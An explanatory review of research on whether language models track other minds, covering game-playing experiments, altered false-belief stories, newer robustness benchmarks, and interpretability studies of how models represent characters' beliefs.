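The general rule for influence play is *p*′ = *p* + η(*a* − *p*) + κ(*w* − *q*). Here *a* is 1 if the employer didn't inspect and 0 otherwise, *w* is 1 if the employee worked and 0 otherwise, and *q* is the employee's estimate of how likely the employer thought the employee was to work. If κ is zero, the rule reduces to fictitious play. Influence players tend to switch back and forth, and *Preserved higher-order mentalising during strategic interactions after medial prefrontal cortex damage* (Hsieh,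 Konovalov and colleagues, 2026) treats this alternation as a mark of theory of mind in the same game.

The other game, from *A neural signature of adaptive mentalization* (Buergi, Aydogan and colleagues, 2026), is rock-paper-scissors against programs that reason to a fixed depth, with 40 rounds against each. A level-0 opponent tends to repeat its own recent moves. A level-1 opponent assumes that the player is level 0, and a level-2 opponent allows for a level-1 player. If both sides have mostly played paper so far, the next round looks like this.

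| Opponent | What it expects from the player | What it plays | Winning reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Level 0 | Nothing in particular | Paper, from habit | Scissors |
| Level 1 | Paper, from habit | Scissors | Rock |
| Level 2 | Scissors, to beat its paper | Rock | Paper |

To win, a player has to reason exactly one level deeper than the opponent. The player isn't told the opponent's level but can infer it from the opponent's moves over time. Suppose the player starts by considering the three levels equally likely, and assumes that an opponent makes the move listed for its level in the table 80 percent of the time and each other move 10 percent of the time. If the opponent plays rock, the probability that it is level 2 rises from one third to 80 percent.

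### Reading a strategy off the choices

To find out how someone is playing, researchers write several candidate strategies as equations. Each candidate assigns a probability to every possible next move, given the game so far. The researchers adjust each candidate's parameters, such as η and κ, to make the player's actual moves as probable as possible. They then compare the candidates, either by penalizing extra parameters or by testing predictions on moves left out of the fitting. For the inspection game, Sohail and colleagues also simulated games with the winning candidate to check whether it worked, switched and earned as often as the real player.

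They also told some models to predict the opponent's choice before making their own. They didn't give GPT-5 this instruction because it already reasons before it answers.

| Player in the inspection game | Rounds won | Best-fitting strategy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 54.5% | Influence play |
| GPT-5 | 53.3% | Influence play |
| GPT-4.1 | 37.1% | Reinforcement learning |
| GPT-4.1, predicting first | 55.6% | Influence play |
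| DeepSeek | 35.9% | Reinforcement learning |
| DeepSeek, predicting first | 50.2% | Fictitious play |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 28.4% | None beat a fixed rate of working |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, predicting first | 44.8% | Influence play |

Without the instruction, the weaker models barely played the game. DeepSeek shirked in almost 99 percent of rounds. With the instruction, GPT-4.1 did as well as people, which suggests that it could already reason about the employer but didn't unless told to.

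In rock-paper-scissors against opponents at three levels of sophistication (0, 1 and 2), GPT-5 scored higher than people and DeepSeek at every level. With each extra level, GPT-5's average score rose by about 0.06 points per round, while people's fell by 0.03 and DeepSeek's by 0.23. GPT-5 tended to play one level above its opponent against all three. People and DeepSeek adapted clearly to level 0, only partly to level 1 and not reliably to level 2.

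The comparison favoured GPT-5 in some ways. Its prompt listed the last ten rounds, while people had to remember them, and it had no time limit, while people had three seconds to choose. The people also may not have played as well as they could, since Sohail and colleagues recruited them online as part of a two-hour study. In Buergi's own experiments, about 78 percent of the 86 people who faced the programs worked out their opponents' levels, and on average they scored above chance even against level 2. GPT-5's lead over people might shrink under equal conditions, but these differences don't affect its lead over DeepSeek, which saw the same ten rounds.

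### Does a good fit show how the model works?

These results are probably the strongest behavioural evidence for belief tracking so far, because the opponent adapts, so a memorised answer is of little use, and strategies that ignore the opponent fit GPT-5's choices worse. But the fit alone does not show that GPT-5 represents what its opponent believes.

Keller and Eisenmann cite the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses and the machinery that runs the procedure. A player's choices are good evidence of which problem it has solved but weaker evidence of the procedure it used, as the rock-paper-scissors data show. The strategy that best fitted GPT-5's choices updates the confidence assigned to each level by a rule of thumb. Buergi and colleagues' rival strategy, CHASE, uses Bayes' rule, as in the calculation above. Without the penalty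 for extra parameters, the two strategies fitted GPT-5's choices equally well.

The model that fits best in a comparison can still fit poorly. Reinforcement learning fit DeepSeek's play in the inspection game best, yet simulated players using it worked on 66 percent of rounds, while DeepSeek worked on 1.4 percent. Influence play did far better for GPT-5 and reproduced how often it worked and won, but its equations miss something in GPT-5's play, since the simulated players switched on 43 percent of rounds and GPT-5 switched on 53 percent.

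A language model may have little insight into its opponent even when a sophisticated strategy fits its choices. Gemini's choices fitted influence play once it had to predict the employer's move before choosing its own, but its predictions were worse than chance. In rock-paper-scissors, CHASE was the best fit for both DeepSeek and people, but DeepSeek played much worse.

A sceptic might suggest that GPT-5 is just good at spotting patterns in sequences. A level-2 opponent's moves follow from the recent history of the game, so a player could learn what the opponent tends to do after certain moves without considering what the opponent expects. The player would then be relying on a rule about behaviour, like "people look for things where they last saw them". Sohail and colleagues didn't include such a general pattern-finder among the candidates they compared. It would help to test GPT-5 against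 an opponent whose moves are just as predictable but don't depend on any expectation about the player. If GPT-5 did equally well, its success against level 2 would be weaker evidence of belief tracking.

Defenders can reply that psychologists apply the same standard to people, since nobody can directly observe a belief about a belief. Researchers fitted the influence play model to human choices and concluded that people reason about what their opponents expect. When GPT-5 makes similar choices, it seems arbitrary to accept that inference for people but reject it for GPT-5.

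This is a fair point against anyone who says that behaviour can never count. But the case for humans doesn't rest on the fit alone. In the inspection game, people with a higher κ switched more and earned more, as the theory predicts. Sohail and colleagues couldn't meaningfully run this check on the language models, because runs of the same model hardly differ. Buergi and colleagues found that people took longer over moves that required deeper reasoning. They also trained a classifier to estimate from brain scans how much a person had just revised their view of the opponent's level. For people it hadn't been trained on, its estimates had an average correlation of 0.82 with the revisions that CHASE inferred from their choices, and 0.67 in a new sample.

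A brain region can be active during a task without being necessary for it. Imaging studies had linked the medial prefrontal cortex to theory of mind, but Hsieh and colleagues found that 33 people with damage there earned as much in the inspection game as people without it, and relied on influence play to the same degree. The only difference was that they were slower.

Applying the same standard to language models would therefore mean looking inside them too. OpenAI keeps GPT-5's parameters private, so outside researchers have to study open-weight models instead. Some of them have already found internal signals in these models that correspond to characters' beliefs.

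## The case that language models rely on surface patterns

A language model that answers false-belief questions from their wording should still attribute a false belief when a researcher makes the character's belief true but keeps the misleading label or moved object in the story. Perner and Ruffman raised a similar suspicion about infants, who might pass false-belief tests by following a rule about behaviour. Researchers have often found the predicted mistake in language models, though mostly in older ones, and they disagree about what it means.

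### Ullman's eight alterations

Ullman started with two stories that GPT-3.5 had handled correctly. In one, Sam finds an opaque bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". In the other, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box while John is away. GPT-3.5 gave a 98 percent probability that John would think the cat was in the basket. Ullman then altered each story in four ways, each of which should change the answer.

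| Alteration | Right answer | GPT-3.5's answer | Why a belief tracker shouldn't be fooled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The bag is transparent | Popcorn | Chocolate (95%) | Sam can see the popcorn |
| Sam cannot read | Anything but a confident "chocolate" | Chocolate (98%) | The label tells her nothing |
| A friend has told Sam to ignore the label because the bag holds popcorn, and she believes the friend | Popcorn | Chocolate (97%) | She already knows that the label is wrong |
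| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Popcorn | Chocolate (87%) | She knows what she put in |
| The cat's containers are transparent (the basket becomes a glass chest) | Box | Chest (94%) | John can see the cat when he comes in |
| The cat sits on the containers, not in them, and John looks around the room | Box | Basket (97%) | He can see the cat |
| Mark phones John to say that he will move the cat to the box, and John believes him | Box | Basket (97%) | John knows about the move |
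| The question is about Mark | Box | Basket (99%) | Mark moved the cat himself |

The last alteration may be the most damaging because it needs no special materials and almost no new events. Ullman suggests that a model could fail it by learning that people in such stories look where the object isn't and applying this to every character. The larger Olmo2 model had a related problem with the character who moved the object.

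GPT-3.5 also gave inconsistent answers about Sam's belief in the transparent-bag test. It said that Sam believed the bag was full of chocolate, but when Ullman had it complete "She is delighted to have found this bag. She loves eating", the most likely completion was popcorn, at 58 percent. A system with a single record of Sam's belief should not give both answers. In an earlier version of the paper, Ullman had reported chocolate for that completion too. He traced the difference to an extra space between two sentences of his prompt.

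Two of the cat stories are more debatable, since someone who has just opened a door might head for the basket out of habit. Ullman tried to allow for this, but GPT-3.5 still chose the wrong transparent container when the story said that John looked carefully around the room, and it also failed when the cat's tail stuck out of an opaque box.

*Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (Shapira et al., 2024) applied the same changes systematically. Its title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's posture. On the transparent-container stories, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were each right only 18.8 percent of the time. Guessing between the two possible answers would have scored 50 percent, but the models usually gave the answer on the container's label. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty et al., 2024) closely reproduced these scores.

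Hu and colleagues, who include Ullman, later pointed out that some of the wording in the Clever Hans items might encourage the error. In one item, an engineer finds a hard drive of audio files whose label, "confusingly", reads "video files", and her boss tells her to ignore the label. The word "confusingly" is a hint that someone is about to be confused. The Clever Hans study suggested that training models to be cooperative might make them give too much weight to a false label just because the user mentioned it. The 2024 comparison by Strachan and colleagues found that people also did worse on altered items, although the models did much worse than people.

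### How later models do on such items

Ullman's stories are public, so newer models may have seen them in training along with the answers, as he foresaw. To avoid this, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn wrote new stories on the same principles for *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026). In one, a see-through shoebox labelled "nike shoes" but containing children's toys replaces Sam's bag.

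GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini, which all reason at length before answering, were given two questions on each of seven alterations, all but the one about the person who moved the object. Full marks required a right answer and a sound explanation. On five of the alterations, including the see-through shoebox, Claude scored 10 points out of 10, R1 and Grok-3-mini scored 9, and GPT-5 scored 8.5. With its reasoning switched off, Claude scored 7. In one error, it said that a man who had just packed toys into a box would believe his own false label. When asked why, it corrected its answer.

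De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more reliable at something they could already do. The test is small, with one story per alteration, but it shows that most of GPT-3.5's failures are not typical of later models.

The other two alterations made the containers transparent and replaced "in" with "on". Every model failed both, except GPT-5, which got half marks on the first. In the "on" version, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. According to the story, Adu comes back not knowing what happened while he was away. De Haan and colleagues think he would notice the flower at once, and that the models fail because this is obvious only to someone who can picture the room. But they left out Ullman's sentence in which the returning character looks around, and Claude's reasoning that Adu would look where he had left the flower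 is defensible. Without that sentence, or a group of people answering the same questions, these failures are weak evidence that the models rely on surface patterns.

A more worrying result concerns stories in which nobody is mistaken. De Haan and colleagues reproduce scores that Hyunwoo Kim and others published in 2025 for ParaphrasedToMi, a reworded set of stories modelled on the Sally task. The average score hides a difference between the scores for false and true beliefs.

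| Model | False-belief questions | True-belief questions | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% | 59.5% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5% | 38.5% | 64.5% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |

As o3-mini reasoned more, it did better on false beliefs and worse on true ones, while its average score barely changed. Longer reasoning seems to have made the model more inclined to assume that someone in the story must be wrong. A person who suspects a trick question might do the same, so this isn't necessarily a failure to understand belief. o1, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model, instead got somewhat better on true beliefs with more reasoning. Still, the false-belief results alone would have made o3-mini look nearly perfect at tracking beliefs.

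Surveys of the field lag behind the newest models. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) reports that newer models solve many standard tests but still tend to fail when the tests are changed in simple ways. Its examples of newer models, GPT-4o and o1-mini, are both from 2024.

### Is the missing step about beliefs or about transparency?

Pi and colleagues tested whether models fail the transparent-container story because they don't know what transparency implies. They did this by adding one missing inference to the story at a time. In their example, a container of ice cream is labelled "jam". Anna, who has never seen the container, reads the label and is delighted to have found it. The model must say whether she loves eating ice cream or jam. They used 14 such stories and ran each version 20 times.

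| Wording | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The container is "transparent" | 22% | 20% |
| The container is "see-through" | 19% | 20% |
| It is transparent and "anyone can see inside" it | 19% | 20% |
| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| Anna looks carefully at the container, then reads the label | 33% | 36% |
| She reads, looks and recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |
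| She reads, looks and recognises what the label says | Not tested | 27% |
| She reads, looks and visualises what is inside | Not tested | 56% |

Explaining transparency made no difference, so a gap in knowledge about materials is an unlikely cause. Saying that Anna looked helped somewhat, but both models still did worse than guessing. GPT-4 did well only when the story said that she recognised the contents. The two rows below that one are controls, which show that GPT-4 wasn't just responding to a longer story, a greater distance from the label, or a mention of something mental, although each of these may have helped a little.

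GPT-4's difficulty was therefore mostly in inferring what Anna knew from what she could see. Pi and colleagues regard such inferences as part of theory of mind, which seems right, since a false-belief task largely tests the ability to work out what someone knows from what they have seen. In the version GPT-4 got right, the story says that Anna recognises the ice cream, so there is nothing left to infer about her belief.

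But the result also counts against the simplest sceptical account. If GPT-4 had merely been repeating the label, telling it what Anna recognised should not have mattered so much. It used that information to work out what she liked, and its accuracy rose in 13 of the 14 stories. It could reason from a belief it was given, but often failed to work out the belief for itself. The experiment used a version of GPT-4 from June 2023. GPT-5, Claude and R1 all got the see-through shoebox right, so some language models can do this particular step.

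### Tests with matched questions about facts

Small changes can also cause language models to make mistakes on questions that have nothing to do with minds. Song and colleagues review evidence that rewording a question without altering its logic, reordering its information or adding irrelevant details can change a model's answer. A modest drop in accuracy on altered belief stories might therefore have a cause unrelated to beliefs. To find out, researchers need comparison questions that don't involve beliefs but are otherwise equally hard.

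Getachew and Saparov (2025), in *Language Models Might Not Understand You*, generate such questions automatically. Their program moves characters at random among a set of rooms, where each character sees only what happens in the same room. A few of the moves are fixed in advance so that someone ends up with an outdated belief. A typical story has 100 moves, and the model then gets one of these questions:

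- **Belief:** Where does Bob think Charlie thinks Alice is?
- **Fact about people:** When Bob and Charlie were in the same room as Alice, where did Alice go?
- **Fact about objects:** the same question about a story in which someone moves things from room to room.

Every model did far worse on the belief question than on the first factual question, though the two have the same answer. This includes GPT-5.4 and the Qwen 3.5 and DeepSeek V4 models, all from 2026. GPT-5.4 beat GPT-4 on the belief question by only nine percentage points. Whenever the Qwen models got the factual question wrong, they also got the matching belief question wrong. Whether the facts concerned people or objects made little difference for most models.

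This is better evidence than the altered stories, because the factual question controls for the length of the story and the difficulty of remembering it. The control is imperfect because the factual question names the event the model has to find, while the belief question requires the model to work out which of 100 moves matters. A model might understand whose belief is at issue and still fail to find the right move. GPT-4's most common error was to answer that there was not enough information, which is weaker evidence against it than naming the wrong room would be. R1 often ran out of space while reconstructing the story. The task is not unreasonably hard for people, however, since twelve students who answered belief questions about such stories averaged 96 percent.

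Some errors look like shortcuts. Models often named the room where the characters first met instead of the room Alice moved to next. Of the models that Getachew and Saparov compared, OpenAI's o3-mini did best on questions about one person's belief but worst on beliefs about beliefs, where it made this error especially often. If a general ability produced its answers to the easier questions, that ability didn't extend far beyond them.

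Familiarity with a story also affects scores. GPT-4 and R1 scored 100 percent on a five-event copy of the Sally story, but on randomly generated belief stories of the same length, GPT-4 scored 75 percent and R1 87 percent. Both models still got most answers right on the unfamiliar stories, but their perfect scores on the familiar one overstated what they could do.

### Asking for every belief in the story

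A model can also give the right answer while misrepresenting some of the characters' beliefs. Suppose Alice puts a ball in a box, Bob leaves, and she moves it to a basket. A model may correctly say that Bob will look in the box, but also say that Bob believes Alice thinks the ball is in the basket. The second answer is wrong because Bob doesn't know about the move. The usual question about where Bob will look wouldn't reveal the error.

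Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues (2026) use this example in *OmniToM* to justify a test that scores the whole set of beliefs. They built a reference list of 22,343 statements from 895 short stories, recording the facts of each story and what each character believes. In the first stage, a model reads the story and writes its own list. Its score combines the share of its statements that match the reference with the share of the reference statements that it found. In the second stage, the model gets the reference beliefs and labels each one, for example as true or false, or as private or shared.

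Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score on the first stage, 61.6 out of 100, and the best score on the second was 86 percent. Models were better at listing the facts of a story than at listing what particular characters believed. In the second stage, they had particular trouble identifying who had access to a piece of information, scoring between 56 and 75 percent. They labelled beliefs about other people's beliefs slightly more accurately than simple beliefs about the world, so deeper nesting wasn't the main obstacle.

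Models that listed beliefs well did not always answer questions well. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, ranked second of nine at listing beliefs but last at answering ordinary questions about the same stories. Bawatneh and colleagues also found cases in which a model answered every question about a story correctly but credited a character with knowing about an event that happened while the character was away.

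These cases are the most interesting part of the study. The overall scores deserve less weight, partly because Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference lists, and it had scored only 73 against human annotators on a trial set of 21 stories. GPT-5 judged whether statements matched. When Bawatneh and colleagues used Llama 3.3 as the judge instead, scores rose by 14 to 19 points, although the ranking of models stayed much the same. A model may also leave out a belief because it is too obvious to mention. A plainly wrong entry does show that one correct answer is poor evidence that the model has the rest of the story's beliefs right. But it doesn't prove that the model reached its correct answer by a shortcut, since writing an exhaustive list is a separate task in which the model can make other errors.

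### Predicting what someone will do and failing to use it

In a 2025 position paper, *Theory of mind benchmarks are broken for large language models*, Matthew Riemer and colleagues found that models could predict a partner's behaviour without adapting their own to the prediction. For example, if an opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays rock every time, a model may predict "rock" and still fail to play paper. The paper criticised existing tests on these grounds. *Agentic Large Language Models* calls this kind of adaptation functional theory of mind. Hu and colleagues cite a similar finding from 2023, in which GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 could track characters' beliefs but struggled to turn them into appropriate actions.

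One explanation is that the model has the information but doesn't use it unless something in the prompt calls for it. The inspection game seems to support this, because GPT-4.1 did much better when it had to predict the employer's choice before making its own. But the other models' results show that predicting first can help for a different reason.

When Sohail and colleagues made DeepSeek predict first, it won half its rounds, even though its predictions were no better than chance. An employee who decides by tossing a coin also wins half on average, whatever the employer does, because working wins if the employer inspects and shirking wins if the employer doesn't.

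DeepSeek had been shirking almost every round, which made it easy to exploit. Predicting first may have helped it only by breaking this habit. GPT-4.1 is the better example of a gap between predicting and acting. Its predictions were reliably better than chance, so they probably contributed to its improvement.

The gap between passing a belief test and acting on what others believe matters to anyone inferring behaviour from test scores. In Bloom and German's example, two-year-olds adjusted their requests to what a parent had seen, years before they could have passed a false-belief test. Language models can pass the test without making such adjustments, and o3's failure to draw out a listener's hidden beliefs may be another example. A chatbot might correctly answer "Does this teacher think that astronauts can see the Great Wall?" and then write its next reply without using that answer.

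The gap between what models predict and how they act is a reason to test their actions as well as their answers, but it doesn't show that their predictions come from surface heuristics. If a model predicts correctly but acts badly, something other than its predictions is at fault, and a prompt or further training may fix it. Without being told to predict first, GPT-5 played the inspection game about as well as people.

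### The same answers or the same computation

Hu and colleagues distinguish between matching people's answers and matching their computation, which helps explain why the evidence seems to conflict. Most of the favourable evidence concerns the answers, while researchers who alter the stories usually mean to test the computation. A model could match people's answers on the standard tests and still compute them differently, so both camps may be right.

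There is also a more demanding claim, that the computation works like a theory. On this account, people have a rough causal model of how beliefs and desires lead to actions, and they run it backwards. Suppose someone who wants milk would open the fridge 90 percent of the time if he believed there was milk in it, and 10 percent of the time if he didn't. If both beliefs were equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

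P(believes there is milk | opens fridge) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9.

Now suppose he is holding cheese that he needs to put away. He would open the fridge whatever he believed about the milk, so both probabilities are close to 1 and the answer falls back to 0.5. The theory handles the new case without further learning. A system that had only learned to associate opening a fridge with wanting and expecting milk would still give 0.9. Ullman's alterations test for this kind of mistake.

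The same reasoning explains why Hu and colleagues distrust progress on published tests. They imagine a multiplication program that stores a table of answers and adds a row whenever someone finds an error. It fails less and less often but never learns to multiply. A company could produce the same illusion by updating a model on the questions it got wrong, which Hu and colleagues call "training away". They recommend testing open models whose parameters no longer change. They also favour benchmarks that keep a principle fixed while varying the situation. For example, a model might learn that people save effort by crossing a bridge instead of walking around a pit, then be tested on a case where someone climbs through a hole in a wall.

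Requiring a language model to perform the same computation as people is also problematic, because psychologists disagree about what people compute. Some think we simulate other people by imagining what we would do in their place, while others think we often read mental states directly from visible cues. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that people, too, sometimes use lookup tables for multiplication. It would be unfair to require a language model to apply a theory every time if people don't.

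The distinction doesn't settle the whole disagreement either, because a model that fails an altered story that people pass has also failed to match their behaviour, just over a wider range of cases. In practice, the two sides disagree about how wide that range must be and whether any range would be enough. De Haan and colleagues treat acting as if one had a skill as equivalent to having it, so for them each new success answers a little more of the question. Ullman compares a machine that passes these tests to a recorded message telling us to have a nice day, which we can ignore once we know what produced it, however appropriate the words.

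That comparison works only if we know what produced the words. For a language model, finding out means examining its computation, and Hu and colleagues suggest that researchers can use cognitive models, such as the one in the fridge example, to work out what to look for. If a language model runs something like the calculation in that example, its internal activity should contain separate variables for what a character believes, what the character wants and what is true.

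## Whether the beliefs of story characters are represented inside the network

Story tests can distinguish a model that tracks what Sam has seen from one that repeats the label on Sam's bag only if someone has thought to write a story on which the two would answer differently. Even when a model passes such a test, a sceptic can usually suggest another shortcut that would explain its success. Researchers can test these explanations by looking inside the network, because each one implies what the network should contain and what should happen if they change it.

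A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers and revises the list through a series of layers. Within a layer, components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. The model produces its next word from the list at the last token. If the model has inferred what Sally believes, that information must be somewhere in these numbers.

### Readable and used information

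In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Wentao Zhu and two co-authors looked for characters' beliefs inside Mistral-7B, a small open model. In one of their stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor either sees the swap or misses it. The researchers added a statement about what the pitcher contains and trained two probes on each of the model's attention heads. One probe predicted whether the statement was true, and the other predicted whether Noor would think so. The first probe worked on many heads. The second failed on most, but its accuracy was over 80 percent on a group of heads in the middle layers.

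A network may not use all the information a probe can detect in it, so the researchers also steered the most informative attention heads and asked the model what the character believes.

| Direction of steering in Mistral-7B | Right when the character saw the change | Right when the character missed it | Right on both versions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Random | 97% | 33% | 32% |
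| Towards "the character believes this" | 96% | 30% | 29% |
| Away from "this is true" | 84% | 49% | 41% |
| Towards "the character believes this and it is false" | 85% | 66% | 58% |

A probe could read the character's belief along the direction in the third row, but pushing the network along that direction changed almost nothing. Zhu and colleagues suspect that a stronger signal for the facts masked it. Pushing along the combined direction in the last row doubled accuracy on false beliefs.

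Steering worked less well on a second model, DeepSeek-7B. The combined direction raised its accuracy on false beliefs from 47 to 74 percent but lowered its accuracy on true beliefs from 73 to 63 percent. The share of stories for which it got both versions right rose only from 37 to 38 percent. Steering seems mostly to have made this model more likely to say that someone was mistaken, as longer reasoning did for o3-mini.

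Researchers can also damage part of a network and see whether it gets worse at tracking characters' beliefs, but they then need to check whether other abilities suffer too. *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity* (2025) found that altering a very small set of parameters lowers theory-of-mind scores. In many models, this also disrupted how the network encodes word positions and weakened its general language understanding, which would hurt performance on any story.

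### The lookback mechanism

*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) gives the most complete account of how a model answers a belief question. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Neither sees what the other does. The prompt says that characters have beliefs only about what they did or observed, and that the model should otherwise answer "unknown". When asked what Bob believes the bottle contains, Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, appears to find the answer in four steps.

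1. It marks each item by its order of appearance. Bob becomes "first character", the bottle "first object" and beer "first drink", while Carla, the cup and coffee get the corresponding second markers.
2. At the word "beer", it stores copies of "first character" and "first object" beside "first drink". This binds the three together.
3. When the question mentions Bob and the bottle, copies of their markers travel to the last token of the prompt. Attention heads there find the earlier token with matching markers and fetch "first drink".
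4. A further search uses "first drink" to find the word itself, and fetches "beer".

Steps 3 and 4 are both lookbacks. In a lookback, the network makes two copies of a marker. One copy, the address, sits beside information that may be useful later, and the other, the pointer, goes where the information will be used. This suits a system that reads a story before the question.

Attention matches the pointer to the address. The attention from a later token *t* to an earlier token *s* is proportional to exp(*q*·*k*/√*d*), where *q* is a list of *d* numbers computed from *t* (including the pointer) and *k* is a list of *d* numbers computed from *s* (including the address). When the pointer and address match, *q*·*k* is large. If the exponent were 6 for "beer" and 1 for "coffee", and these were the only candidates, "beer" would get e⁶/(e⁶ + e¹), or about 99 percent, of the attention.

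To test whether the model works this way, Prakash and colleagues ran it on two stories. Suppose the question about the original story is what Carla believes the cup contains, and the answer is "coffee". In the other story, Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea, so the answer is "tea". The researchers copied the activity at the last token from the tea run into the coffee run, one layer at a time.

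When the researchers copied the activity of a layer after the 56th, the model answered "tea" in all 80 pairs of stories, because the word had already arrived at the last token. When they copied a layer between the 34th and the 52nd, it consistently answered "beer", which is the wrong answer to the original question and doesn't appear in the tea story. A model that had merely associated Carla with a drink would have no obvious reason to give that answer. The lookback account predicts it, because the copied activity represents "first drink" and the first drink in the original story is beer.

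In another experiment, the researchers swapped the markers on the characters and objects. This should change both the pointer and the address, so that they still match and lead to the same drink. If the researchers also held the activity at the drinks fixed, the pointer should lead to the wrong drink. The answer reliably switched only when they held that activity fixed.

Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B showed the same pattern. In these two models the researchers only copied all the activity at a token, while in Llama-3-70B they also isolated the small part that carries the marker. They chose the three models because each answered more than 80 percent of the questions correctly, and they intervened only on stories that the model had got right. Many other models did much worse, including Gemma-3-27B, which scored 53 percent. The lookback mechanism therefore explains how some models succeed,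 but little about why others fail.

### When one character sees another act

Suppose we add to the story that Bob can observe Carla's actions but she can't observe his. The right answer to what Bob believes the cup contains changes from "unknown" to "coffee". According to Prakash and colleagues, the model uses an additional lookback to get this answer. It creates a marker for who can see whom at the sentence that gives this information, and later tokens carry a copy. When the copies match, the model fetches information about Carla, which lets it answer "coffee" when asked about Bob. That information is probably her "second character" marker, but the evidence for this is tentative.

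The evidence for the lookback itself is better. The researchers gave the model a story in which Bob couldn't see Carla, and replaced some of the model's activity with its activity from a version in which he could. Replacing the activity at the sentence about whether Bob could see Carla was enough to change the answer up to layer 23, and replacing it at the question was enough after layer 31. Between those layers, the answer changed only when they replaced both, as we would expect if two copies have to match.

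The mechanism may not extend far beyond simple stories. When the stories had three characters, three objects and three drinks, all three models could still answer correctly if no character observed another, but none could do so consistently if some did.

### Beliefs that conflict with reality

In the restaurant stories, someone fills each container once, and the other character either knows what is in it or doesn't. Like the first ManyBabies 2 experiment, these stories test knowledge against ignorance, but not false belief. Prakash and colleagues did find signs of the same steps when Llama-3-70B processed the oat-milk stories, which include false beliefs. They call this evidence preliminary because those stories didn't allow all of the same experiments. The markers also occupied different parts of the network's activity than in the restaurant stories.

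*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* directly tests cases where a character's belief conflicts with reality. The model is told that Anna believes the cup is blue and that it is really red, in either order, and completes a sentence about what Anna thinks or about the facts. Because the text mentions both colours, the model can't rely on there being only one to copy.

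In three families of open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, the researchers found that the network handles the colour and the point of view separately. One small part of the activity holds a colour but doesn't determine whether it is the cup's real colour or the one Anna believes it is. A part they had found by changing answers about Anna's belief changed answers about reality almost as well. Another part, at the end of the question, selects the point of view. When they transplanted this part from a sentence about someone's belief about a different object in a third colour, the model always switched from the cup's real colour to the colour Anna believed it was, never to the third. The transplanted part evidently carried something like "use the belief".

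Removing the selecting part from OLMo-2-7B cut correct answers about Anna's belief from 96 percent to zero, while removing a random part of the same size made almost no difference. This is good evidence that the model uses this part in normal operation. In the same research, a probe at the colour word in one Qwen model distinguished perfectly between believed and real colours. But the part of the activity there that controlled the answer did not distinguish between them, so relying on the probe would have misled a researcher about which activity controlled the answer.

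*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments that an AI system designed and ran on Pythia-1B, a very small model. The prompts told the model, for example, that James believes the 2026 World Cup final takes place in Los Angeles, and then asked either what James believes or where the final really is. Disabling one attention head cut accuracy on James's belief from 86 to 34 percent and barely affected general text prediction. Disabling three other heads cut accuracy on the real location from 78 to 21 percent and raised accuracy on James's belief to 100 percent. These may be separate mechanisms for belief and fact. But if the prompt names only Los Angeles, the first head could produce the right answer about James's belief by copying that city, and the other three may just be suppressing the copying.

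### Fragile signals for other people's beliefs

A model can have a mechanism for tracking characters' beliefs that works unreliably. Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, repeated the probing experiment with the same kind of story on 12 models from two families, Llama-2 and Pythia. Probes for the facts approached 100 percent accuracy, and reached 95 percent even in the smallest model, which has 70 million parameters. Probes for the character's belief were less accurate, at around 80 percent in Llama-2-13B and 60 percent in Pythia-12B. Accuracy rose with model size and, in the smaller models, with fine-tuning. Probes trained on shuffled labels stayed at chance, so the accuracy didn't come merely from probes flexible enough to fit any labels.

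The researchers then changed the prompts without changing the character's belief. Adding ten random tokens before the statement generally made the belief harder for probes to read, and so did adding an unrelated statement from another story. Even a note clarifying that the statement referred to the end of the story tended to lower accuracy. Probes for the facts stayed at about 95 percent accuracy or above throughout.

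Bortoletto and colleagues conclude that models' representations of facts are robust but their representations of other people's beliefs are brittle. The contrast is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the two probes' tasks aren't equally hard. The swap always happens in these stories, so the true statement is always the one about the new contents, whereas what Noor believes also depends on whether she saw the swap. A tiny model scores 95 percent on the factual question, which suggests that the question is easy. Still, irrelevant text blurred the representation of Noor's belief, which shouldn't happen if that representation is robust.

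To strengthen weak signals, Bortoletto and colleagues computed an average difference in the network's activity between contrasting statements and added it while the model answered. The chat version of Llama-2-13B then got both the true-belief and the false-belief question right for 91 percent of stories, up from 47 percent. Some of the original errors probably occurred because the model used information already in the network poorly.

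### A real mechanism with a narrow range

In the "beer" experiment, the network stored who did what, looked it up by position and gave a predictable wrong answer when researchers redirected the search. Sceptics had doubted that language models contained this kind of structured process. The result refutes the claim that models get belief questions right only by association, at least for the models and stories tested.

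Sceptics can fairly reply that the model was given much of what it needed. The prompt stated when a character has a belief, and the stories stated who could observe whom. In Ullman's transparent-bag story, the model has to infer what Sam can see. GPT-4 mostly failed to do this, although it could reason from a belief once the story supplied one. If a model reliably retrieves what it has stored about who knows what, but often stores the wrong information, it will pass some stories and fail others that differ by a word, and both camps' results would be right.

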